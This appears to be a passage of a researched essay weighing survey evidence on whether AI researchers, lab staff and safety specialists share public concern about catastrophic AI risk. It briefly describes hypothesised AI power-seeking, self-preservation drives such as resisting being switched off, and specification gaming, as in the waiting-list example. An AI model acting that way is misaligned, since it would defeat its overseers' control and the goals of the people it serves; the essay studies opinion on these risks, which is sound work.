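| Hardly at all | 3% | 2% |

The top two answers add up to 59 percent in 2022 and 55 percent in 2023. With 671 responses, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Portfolio gives the 2024 results for several related questions but not for this one.

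A skeptic can fairly cite this result, since only about one respondent in six thought that misunderstanding had little to do with people's concerns. But the median respondent in the same survey gave a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. It would be odd to see that much risk and also think that people are concerned mainly because they misunderstand AI. Perhaps respondents had other concerns in mind, or thought the public expected something far worse than a 5 percent risk, or those who blamed misunderstanding mostly gave less than 5 percent. All of these could be partly true.

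### Which concerns did they have in mind?

The question doesn't specify which people or which concerns it covers. A respondent thinking of a relative who believes a chatbot is plotting against him could correctly answer "almost entirely", while one thinking of Geoffrey Hinton could hardly give that answer. The question is also about where a concern comes from, and a concern that began in a misunderstanding can still be correct. Someone who fears AI only because of a film has misunderstood AI research, whether or not AI is dangerous.

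The ratings of 11 scenarios show which concerns researchers share. In 2023, 86 percent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79 percent for AI manipulating public opinion, 73 percent for dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses, 73 percent for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and 71 percent for worsening inequality. Misaligned AI ranked lower when Grace and colleagues ordered the scenarios by the share who chose "extreme concern". A powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe came seventh, and AI with the wrong goals gradually reducing the human role in decisions came tenth. The order was much the same in 2024, with the three scenarios ranked just after false information and manipulation at 69 to 72 percent and the two misaligned-AI scenarios well below them. Grace and colleagues warn that respondents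 can rate a scenario highly because they think it especially likely or because they think it especially disastrous, and the answers don't show which.

The public shares some of the researchers' concerns. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, which Grace and colleagues cite, 85 percent were concerned about misleading deepfakes, almost the same as the share of researchers concerned about false information. On jobs, 47 percent of researchers were concerned, compared with 50 percent in the YouGov poll and 68 percent in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of registered voters. The three job questions differed in severity. AI Impacts asked researchers about automation that leaves most people economically powerless, while YouGov asked only about AI replacing jobs.

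Most respondents therefore can't have been thinking of deepfakes when they blamed misunderstanding, because they share that concern. They were more likely thinking of dramatic futures, such as machines that turn on their makers. If so, the vagueness of the question explains little, because those futures are closest to the ones they gave a 5 percent chance.

### Perhaps the public expects far worse

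A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and think most worried people put it at 50 percent. She would then believe that most of their worry is mistaken, and might well blame misunderstanding.

Kestin and Soares polled a Harvard audience before a talk on AI extinction and got a mean answer of 50.5 percent. That is about three times the 16.2 percent that researchers gave to the question the poll was adapted from. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in the question and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

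That audience does not represent the public, whose own estimate is hard to pin down. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI in two ways. The answers differed by a factor of almost a million, and were lower when the question included the odds of some other unlikely events. Depending on its format, a survey could therefore find the public far more frightened than researchers or far less.

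This explanation, though, depends only on what researchers *believe* the public expects, and they may be poor judges of that. The same 671 people said how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10 percent said "a lot", and 44 percent said "not much", although the actual forecasts were spread over many decades. If researchers underestimate how much they differ from their own colleagues, their account of why the public worries deserves little weight. Researchers who answer the misunderstanding question are giving their impression of what other people think, and skill at machine learning doesn't help with that.

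Researchers may also expect a different kind of catastrophe from the one they think the public fears. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median answer was "even chance" or higher for every trait except "take actions to attain power", which is central to a well-known argument that AI poses an extinction-level danger. Someone who thinks that trait unlikely could still see a 5 percent chance of a disaster in which terrorists use AI to build a virus, and could attribute fear of power-seeking machines to science fiction.

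If this explanation is right, the 55 percent figure means that many researchers see less danger than they think the public sees. This gives some support to the knowledge version of the outsider claim, in which concern falls as knowledge rises, but it is not evidence that researchers see no danger.

### Are they the same researchers?

The two results would be easy to reconcile if half the field were alarmed and the other half thought the alarm was a mistake. AI Impacts gave the five-outcome question to every participant, so the 671 people who judged other people's concerns also estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome themselves. It remains unclear how their answers to the two questions were related.

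Among all respondents, 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If the same share of the random quarter did so, and 55 percent of that quarter blamed misunderstanding, at least 13 percent must have done both, because the two shares add up to 113 percent. The table shows some of the possible splits.

| Of those who blamed misunderstanding, share giving 5% or more | Of everyone else, share giving 5% or more | Share of all respondents who did both |
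|---|---|---|
| 24% | 100% | 13% |
| 40% | 80% | 22% |
| 58% | 58% | 32% |

The top row is close to impossible, because it requires everyone who said "somewhat", "not much" or "hardly at all" to have given at least 5 percent. The bottom row assumes that the two opinions are unrelated, which is also unlikely, since people who think a danger is small have more reason to call fear of it confused. Something like the middle row seems the best guess. It would mean that about a fifth of all respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction while blaming other people's concerns largely on misunderstanding.

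At a higher threshold the two groups could be separate, because only 38 percent gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10 percent, and 38 and 55 add up to less than 100.

Grace and colleagues don't report the two answers together, but they published the anonymized data, so anyone can count the combinations. They could build on Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which reanalyzed the survey's forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. That paper was about dates, but *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post announcing the work, says the code is open for anyone to run their own analysis.

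It would be useful to know how dangerous AI seems to the researchers who attribute public concern to misunderstanding. If their median estimate of the danger were 1 percent, more than a quarter of all respondents would both blame misunderstanding and put the danger at 1 percent or less. That is close to the skeptics' position, and it would make the outsider claim much stronger. A median of 5 percent would show that a researcher can blame misunderstanding without thinking that the danger is negligible.

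### What researchers think of the arguments themselves

Researchers could think that public concern about AI rests on misunderstanding and still find the case for concern sound. AI Impacts asked researchers directly about both of the main arguments, one about goals and the other about machines that improve themselves.

One survey used a summary of the risk by Stuart Russell, who had answered Etzioni in 2016. He argues that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A written goal mentions only some of the things people care about, and a system that pursues it hard enough will sacrifice the rest whenever that helps. For instance, an AI told to shorten a hospital's waiting list could make it nearly impossible to join the list. Norbert Wiener described this problem in 1960.

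In 2023, 41 percent of respondents called this a "very important problem" and another 13 percent put it "among the most important problems in the field". On difficulty, 36 percent rated it harder than other problems in AI and 21 percent much harder. Researchers rated it more important, urgent and difficult than they had in 2016. Since more than half of the respondents rated it so highly, the argument can't be a layman's misunderstanding of AI research, though these ratings don't show what researchers think of the laymen who repeat it.

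Respondents did not generally think that working on Russell's problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Their view is a milder version of Andrew Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars, since Ng saw no productive work to do at all. People can also agree with Russell without believing that AI will cause extinction, because an AI that games its instructions may do only limited harm, such as disrupting a waiting list.

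The second argument is the feedback loop that I. J. Good described. In the version AI Impacts used, AI systems come to do nearly all research and development, and within five years this makes technological progress more than ten times faster. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. The median respondent also put the chance of explosive technological improvement at 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty. Researchers as a group don't expect explosive improvement within two years, but they don't think the idea rests on a misunderstanding.

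### More safety research, at no agreed speed

Support for more AI safety research has grown across the surveys. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority was 49 percent in 2016, 68 percent in 2022, 70 percent in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 72 percent in 2024. Most of the growth came between the first two waves, which had 167 and 263 answers. Each of those two figures has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so the 19-point rise is much larger than chance would explain. The later increases are too small to mean much.

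If 70 percent of respondents want more safety research and 55 percent attribute public concern to misunderstanding, at least 25 percent hold both views. Researchers can therefore think the public misunderstands AI and still want more work on its risks.

It is less clear which risks they mean. The survey defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the potential risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and gave four examples: research on long-term existential risks, making algorithms easier for people to interpret, proving mathematically that software behaves as specified, and studying policies that would maximize the public benefits of AI. A researcher who dismisses the risk of extinction but has seen a medical program fail on some patients would still have good reason to want more safety research. AI Impacts showed half of the 2023 respondents a fifth example,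 about bias in AI models, and their answers were no different from the other half's.

Researchers agree much less about speed. AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the usual worry that only careful developers would slow down. In 2023, 35 percent chose slower progress (5 percent much slower, 30 percent somewhat slower), 27 percent the current speed, and 39 percent faster progress (23 percent somewhat faster, 16 percent much faster). Portfolio reports 34 percent for slower, 29 percent for the current speed and 34 percent for faster in 2024.

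People who fear catastrophe may still not want slower progress, because they may think that AI will also cure diseases or that delay has its own dangers. But if almost everyone in the field saw a large and avoidable risk, opinion would probably not split this evenly. The poll that Sandle reported in 2026 leaned much further towards slowing down, but its recruitment method is unknown, so it can't be used as evidence that opinion has changed.

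### Researchers and the American public

The best-known comparison of experts with the public is a 2025 study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Portfolio reports that 56 percent of AI experts in the study expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults.

The 39-point gap is far too large for wording to explain, especially since both groups answered the same question. The public is clearly more pessimistic about AI's general effect than the people who work on it, which is the strongest support any poll has given to the knowledge version of the outsider claim. We would also expect this result if most researchers think the public worries too much.

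Pew's survey is much less informative about catastrophe. The 83 percent of adults who did not expect AI to have a positive effect include people who were neutral, undecided or mildly worried about jobs, so the figure doesn't show how many fear for humanity's survival. The 56 percent of experts who did expect a positive effect may also include some who have that fear. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 percent of respondents were net optimists, and nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. They would presumably have told Pew that they expected a positive effect. Generation Lab's 2023 poll of American computer science professors found similar optimism, with 72 percent optimistic about where AI will end up and 17 percent pessimistic.

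The median probability that researchers gave to an *extremely good* outcome also fell, from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022, and stayed there in 2023.

The two surveys also cover different periods. Pew's question covers the 20 years to 2045. AI Impacts' respondents, taken together, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 in the 2023 wave and by 2042 in the 2024 wave. Pew's question is therefore largely about the years before HLMI, while the five-outcome question is about the long run after it arrives. An expert could expect two good decades followed by a serious risk, while an ordinary American could expect layoffs and fake videos to make the next two decades bad but nothing worse to follow.

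People who know more about AI aren't always less concerned about it. In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, the third of voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned than the rest, which fits the idea that knowledge reduces concern. But Grace and colleagues found that the researchers they surveyed, who know AI far better than casual users, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. The questions were not identical, so this is a rough comparison.

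In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project that Portfolio cites, the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71 percent of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10 percent. If those experts are right, the public underestimates how fast AI is advancing, and correcting that mistake could make people more worried.

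## Does concern fall with expertise and closeness to the most advanced systems?

According to the knowledge version of the outsider claim, learning how AI works makes people less afraid of it. If so, a professor with thousands of citations should worry less than a new PhD student, and people who train the largest models should worry less than people who read about them. Comparing researchers with each other tests this better than comparing researchers with voters, because researchers all have technical training and answer the same questions.

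### Seniority and citations

Grace and colleagues grouped respondents to the 2023 survey by their citations, the year they began a PhD, and their years in their current field, then counted how many in each group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

| Group | Gave 5% or more |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
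| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Began PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Began PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in field | 48.0% |

Citations make almost no difference. Even among researchers with at least 10,000 citations, a total few scientists ever reach, the share is within two points of the average. Concern does seem to fall a little with time in the field, as the knowledge version of the claim predicts. Someone with 20 years' experience also counts in the 5-year and 10-year rows, so the gap between newcomers and veterans is probably wider than the table shows.

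The slope may also be due to chance. Grace and colleagues give no group sizes for these percentages, but their charts of forecasts by seniority use groups of 36 to 65 people. With 50 people the margin of error is about 14 points, more than the difference between veterans and the average. If the slope is real, knowledge is only one possible cause. A researcher who started before 2003 has seen AI fall short of big promises before, which could make her a better judge of the current ones or slow to notice that something has changed. Either way, nearly half of the veterans put the chance of the worst outcome at 5 percent or more.

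### Industry, academia and region

Respondents in industry and academia were equally worried at the median, but those in industry were slightly more hopeful. Their median probabilities were 12.75 percent for an extremely good outcome and 30 percent for an on balance good one, compared with 10 and 25 percent in academia. This is weak evidence about closeness to advanced systems, because "industry" includes a bank's fraud-detection team as well as the people who train models at OpenAI.

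Region matters more. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. They gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome (15 percent, against 10 percent in North America) and, as described above, to extinction or disempowerment. Someone who expects very powerful machines soon has reason to raise both figures. There is no reason to think a degree from Beijing teaches more or less about neural networks than one from Toronto, so the regional gap shows that researchers' estimates can differ by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to expertise.

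### Researchers who had thought about it more

The median estimated probability of extinction or disempowerment was 9 percent among people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines and 5 percent among those who had thought little about them. This conflicts with the claim that concern falls with knowledge, at least if thinking about a subject counts as knowledge of it.

Grace and colleagues also report a much larger gap, which is almost certainly wrong. In one table, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10 percent, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. But the next table gives both groups a median of 5 percent, which is impossible if 71 percent of one group answered above 10. The totals don't fit either. With 1,113 and 621 people in the two groups, those percentages amount to about 1,000 people above 10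 percent. Only about 1,030 people in the whole survey gave 10 percent or more, which would leave about 30 among the 970 respondents who had thought a moderate amount.

Two swapped figures would explain the error. The table says that, among those who had thought a lot, 71 percent gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance and 41 percent gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10 percent chance. If these figures were swapped, 38 percent of the two groups combined would be above the threshold for an extremely bad outcome, which matches the survey as a whole. Those who had thought more would also be slightly more hopeful than the others, consistent with the medians in the next table (15 percent against 10 for an extremely good outcome). The real gap in concern would then be 41 percent against 34.

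Even a small gap could have several causes. Thinking about AI's social impact may make people worry, or people who already worry may think about it more. Grace and colleagues mention both explanations and can't separate them. A third explanation fits the figures better than the second, since worry alone wouldn't make people more hopeful. People who believe AI will become very powerful may find its social impact worth thinking about, and the same belief may lead them to put more probability on both very good and very bad outcomes.

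A one-time survey can't settle this question. That would take a study that followed the same researchers for years and recorded whether their estimates changed before or after they read the arguments.

### Two kinds of knowledge

Technical skill and familiarity with the arguments about risk may have opposite effects on concern. Severin Field tried to measure both in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is researchers' slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied, about 10 percent. He also sent the survey to about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work.

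He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings for four of the statements show how the professions compare.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
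| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Academics and people in industry gave nearly the same answers, while safety researchers gave very different ones. But the groups were tiny. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them, and the industry figures are consistent with a group of fourteen.

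Surprisingly, the groups barely differ in the last row. About half of all respondents agreed that advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, which is a central premise of the argument for concern. Many of them must doubt a later step, such as the claim that people would fail to notice those drives or to stop a system that had them.

Field describes two camps, one that sees AI as a "controllable tool" and one that sees it as an "uncontrollable agent", based on which answers went together. People who thought the risks overstated also tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that an off switch will be enough. These correlations don't show that the field has split in two, because a single scale from relaxed to alarmed, with most people somewhere in the middle, would also produce them. If half the respondents had strongly agreed that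 the risks are overstated and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation would have been 2. It was 1.19, which fits a spread of opinion better than two opposed blocs.

Of all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Like the researchers who attributed public concern to misunderstanding, they seem to think the danger is real but overstated.

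### Who knew what

Field then tested respondents' familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from safety research. The safety concepts included *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. They also included *scalable oversight*, methods for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

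Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58 percent said the same of scalable oversight. The abstract overstates this unfamiliarity by saying that only 21 percent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, a claim readers are likely to repeat. In the results, 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Respondents also had gaps in their own subject. Forty-three percent had, at most, heard the name of empirical risk minimization, a textbook principle for fitting a model to data, compared with 33 percent for the alignment problem.

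Researchers appear better informed in an earlier survey. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which came largely from the team behind Zhang's forecasting survey, machine learning researchers on average reported moderate familiarity with AI safety. The team described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. A researcher who studies why image classifiers fail in fog could be familiar with safety in this sense without having come across the term "instrumental convergence".

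Field found that respondents who knew the safety concepts were more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. But the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning and engineering concepts.

Both findings are weak. The 15 percent is three or four people. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The few safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are very worried, probably contributed to that correlation.

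Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. That is possible, but the data would look the same if skeptics had decided early on that the subject was a waste of time and never learned its terms. People who know what a "rising sign" is are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that doesn't show that doubts about astrology come from ignorance. Still, the finding weakens appeals to authority. If two thirds of a group of experts can't explain a central argument, their doubts about the conclusion are weak evidence about whether the argument is sound.

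Field's other experiment could have shown that knowledge causes concern. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, including a piece by Stuart Russell on the danger of misaligned goals and a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, and asked the same questions before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result gives a little support to the idea that researchers' opinions don't depend on whether they have read five minutes' worth of argument.

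### Interviews with researchers inside and outside the labs

The people closest to the most advanced systems are the staff of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four used to. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the rest worked at other companies and nonprofits.

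The subject was the feedback loop that I. J. Good described, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, from tools that speed up programmers to systems that handle parts of a project and then to systems that run whole research cycles alone. One lab scientist called the point of self-improvement "an event horizon" and said he couldn't picture what would happen beyond it.

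Academics were more skeptical than lab researchers about explosive growth. The only two people who objected to the term "intelligence explosion" were a postdoctoral fellow and a PhD student, both at universities. If working closely with the technology reduced concern, lab researchers should have been the more skeptical group. The divide was not neat, though, as a professor predicted that humans would become the bottleneck and that companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means".

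The result of 20 out of 25 doesn't represent the field as a whole. The team invited 182 people and 14 percent agreed. It found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight through conference workshops, several of them on self-improving systems or AI agents. The other ten came through personal connections, including a training program for alignment researchers, and through recommendations by earlier interviewees. People who write about self-improving AI are far more likely than other researchers to consider it important. The comparison between lab and university researchers is a little more reliable, since both groups were recruited through the same channels, but each group has only a few people.

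The risks they had in mind also went beyond extinction. They worried most often that power would concentrate in a few hands and that progress would speed up in secret. Someone can therefore call automated AI research a severe risk because one company might come to dominate the economy.

Lab staff might also differ from academics for reasons other than knowledge. A person who expects AI to transform the world has more reason to join a company that is trying to do it, and may own shares that are worth more if investors agree. But lab staff can also use systems that outsiders haven't seen. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected the labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected them to release such models publicly. If labs do keep these models internal, the gap between what lab staff know and what professors know will widen, and surveys of professors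 will become a worse guide to what the best-informed people think.

### Why the large surveys miss lab staff

AI Impacts invites only recent authors, so it misses researchers who spent the previous year training a model for an unpublished product. Portfolio reports that the survey team warned that frontier lab staff are probably underrepresented for this reason.

Invited researchers in industry also reply less often than those in academia. Suppose a lab researcher is half as likely as an academic to have a qualifying paper and, going by the 2023 figure for industry, about 61 percent as likely to reply. She would then be about 30 percent as likely to end up in the results. The one-half figure is a guess, since nobody has published a count of lab staff in the survey. A random sample of frontier lab employees, with a guarantee that their employers would never see the answers, would be far better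 evidence, but none of the surveys described here drew one.

The remaining evidence is public statements by lab staff, which can show that some insiders are concerned but not how common that concern is.

### Letters, a resignation and a number

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Few people are closer to the most advanced systems, so their signatures show that outsiders are not the only people who talk about extinction. The statement does not include an estimate of how likely extinction is, and someone who put the chance at half a percent could readily sign it.

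In July 2026, more than 1,100 people signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The total doesn't show what share of the people who read the letter agreed with it. Even if every signatory worked at a frontier lab, they would be a majority if 2,000 people at those labs had read it, but only about one in eighteen if 20,000 had. People who disagreed had nothing to sign, and some who agreed may not have signed because they feared for their jobs.

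Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. His resignation counts against the claim that lab staff exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, since he gave up equity that hype would have made more valuable. If the most worried employees leave, lab staff will look calmer over time even if nobody changes their mind. But worried people also join the labs to work on safety, so the overall level of concern among staff could rise or fall.

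The same month Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put his own estimate above 10 percent. That figure is close to ordinary, since 51 percent of respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. Hubinger's estimate is useful because he has access to unreleased models. But he also chose to spend his career on the problem, so he is not a typical lab employee.

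### Skeptics of the highest standing

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists well-known estimates of the probability of catastrophe, including 0 percent for LeCun and about 50 percent for Hinton. The list comes from a website run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The paper calls the figures guesstimates, and a campaign group's list is a poor source for exact wording, but Field also describes LeCun's estimate as effectively zero. Differences in technical ability can't explain a gap that large between two men who won the same prize for related work.

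LeCun argues that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to a September 2026 report in Alliancy, a French technology publication. If he is right, the systems that alarm people today are not early versions of the dangerous ones, and warnings that rely on projecting their progress forward are mistaken. But his argument concerns only one method, and the risk would be zero only if whatever replaces language models is easy to control, or if nothing ever replaces them. One of Field's respondents, arguing from the other side, complained that skeptics wrongly assume the warnings are only about language models.

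François Chollet, who created the ARC series of AI reasoning tests and has spent years measuring what AI systems can't do, disputes the feedback loop in Good's argument. As Field and colleagues summarize him, each improvement meets constraints or diminishing returns, so a system that can do AI research wouldn't race beyond human understanding and control. This does less to answer Wiener's argument about machines that pursue the wrong goal, since a system can do that without an intelligence explosion.

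Other skeptics in Field's survey objected to the evidence. One had read one of the survey's texts, which included a scenario of rapid progress by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and saw only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said that forecasters who extend a trend line indefinitely would also have to predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Another respondent thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The objection to trend lines is a good argument against confident dates, but a weaker one against a 5 percent chance of catastrophe at some point, because that estimate doesn't require the trend to continue on schedule.

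The skeptics are as much insiders as the people they disagree with. They show that not everyone who understands AI fears it, though some who understand it do, as Hinton's and Bengio's warnings make clear. These examples don't show which way technical experts lean as a whole. The seniority table is more useful for that than any list of prizewinners.

### Are specialists in the risk its best judges?

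People who study the risk for a living are the most worried group. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25 percent, and a mean of 34 percent, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Nine answered 70 percent or more. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the median among AI researchers on the any-cause version of the 2023 question.

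The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the leaders' question covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, while AI Impacts asked only about AI. Some respondents also assigned most of their probability to disempowerment. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control of their future. The question had the same ambiguity as the AI Impacts wording, though at least these specialists explained how they had read it.

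Specialists' estimates deserve less trust on AI risk than on most other dangers. Most people who work on AI safety entered the field because they had already concluded that AI might be catastrophic, and no catastrophe has yet tested their estimates. Few people become volcanologists because they already believe that a particular mountain is about to erupt, and eruptions regularly show them when they were wrong. The 59 respondents had also accepted an invitation to a meeting about existential risk and agreed to the publication of their answers. A critic of the published results complained that the group had been heavily selected for similar views. Their median of 25 percent shows what committed specialists believe, and would probably have been high even if the true risk were low.

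That isn't a reason to ignore the specialists, who know the arguments best. Someone who has worked through the objections for years may be right where a colleague's first reaction is wrong. But specialists also have prior convictions, and a poll can't separate the effect of those convictions from the effect of their knowledge.

The rest of the field is self-selected too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI experts may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Students who think AI will never amount to much choose other careers, as do some who think it is too dangerous to build. Losing the first group should leave researchers who expect AI to have larger effects, good and bad, than other scientists do, while losing the second should leave them less worried than an impartial group with the same training.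 Measuring each effect would require asking students about the risk before they chose a subject and again ten years later.

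## How far can researchers' estimates be trusted?

People cite the AI Impacts surveys both to show what AI researchers believe and to show how dangerous AI is. The surveys suit the first purpose much better. A poll of airline passengers can show that a third of them are afraid of flying without showing how often planes crash. AI researchers know far more about AI than passengers know about aircraft, so their fears are some evidence about the danger, but how much depends on how well they can estimate such risks. An objection can therefore invalidate the surveys as a measure of risk while barely weakening them as a record of opinion, and the claim that AI risk concern is an outsider view is only about opinion.

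### Two dates for the same event

AI Impacts asks about the arrival of human-level machines in two ways. Some respondents estimate when HLMI will exist, meaning machines that outdo people at every *task*. Others estimate the date of *full automation of labor*, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the year by which respondents as a group gave each a 50 percent chance of happening. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio and the rest from Grace and colleagues.

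| Wave | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The estimated date for automating every job shouldn't be later than the date for automating every task, because jobs consist of tasks. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, since both questions ask only what is feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, wrongly says the occupation question also requires economic deployment.

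Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the task question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents reached the occupation question after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after being asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

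The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked what respondents thought the decades between the two dates would look like. Taken literally, the answers imply that machines will do everything better than people, including AI research, two generations before they can do everyone's job. Probably almost nobody believes that, and the contradiction appears only when the two groups' answers are compared.

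With the same definition, the format of the question also changes the estimated date. Half of the respondents estimated how likely HLMI was within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. In 2023, the 50 percent point was 34 years away (2057) with fixed years and 17 years away (2040) with fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

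AI Impacts blends the answers by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three points (for example, 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2090), averaging the curves, and taking the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. Adamczewski points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls. The 2016 answers on full automation of labor suggest how much these can matter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years, but the averaged curves gave 2136, which was 120 years away. Part of that difference may come from combining the two question formats.

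These problems make the dates much less reliable as predictions, and anyone who says that AI researchers expect human-level machines in 2047 has picked one number from a wide range. The surveys are less compromised as a record of opinion, though the problems suggest that many researchers had no date in mind until AI Impacts asked for one. Answers to the extinction questions look steadier. The three 2023 wordings gave medians of 5 to 10 percent and means of 14 to 19 percent, while the expected wait for human-level machines ranged from 24 years to 93. But all three wordings asked for a probability without giving anything to compare it to, which could have influenced every answer.

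### Lightning and the meaning of 5 percent

In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Their 2023 report includes an experiment in which two groups of college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. One group answered in the usual way. The other first read the odds of some unlikely events unrelated to AI, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were almost a million times lower. Grace and colleagues discuss this as an extreme case of a framing effect.

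If AI researchers reacted in the same way, their median estimate of 5 percent, or 1 in 20, would fall to about 1 in 20 million. That is far below the lightning risk, and hardly anyone would call it a reason for concern.

Grace replied to this objection in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argued that respondents whose real guess was 0.0001 percent, but who felt they had to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Other respondents answered 10 or 50 percent, and it would be strange if they too meant minuscule numbers.

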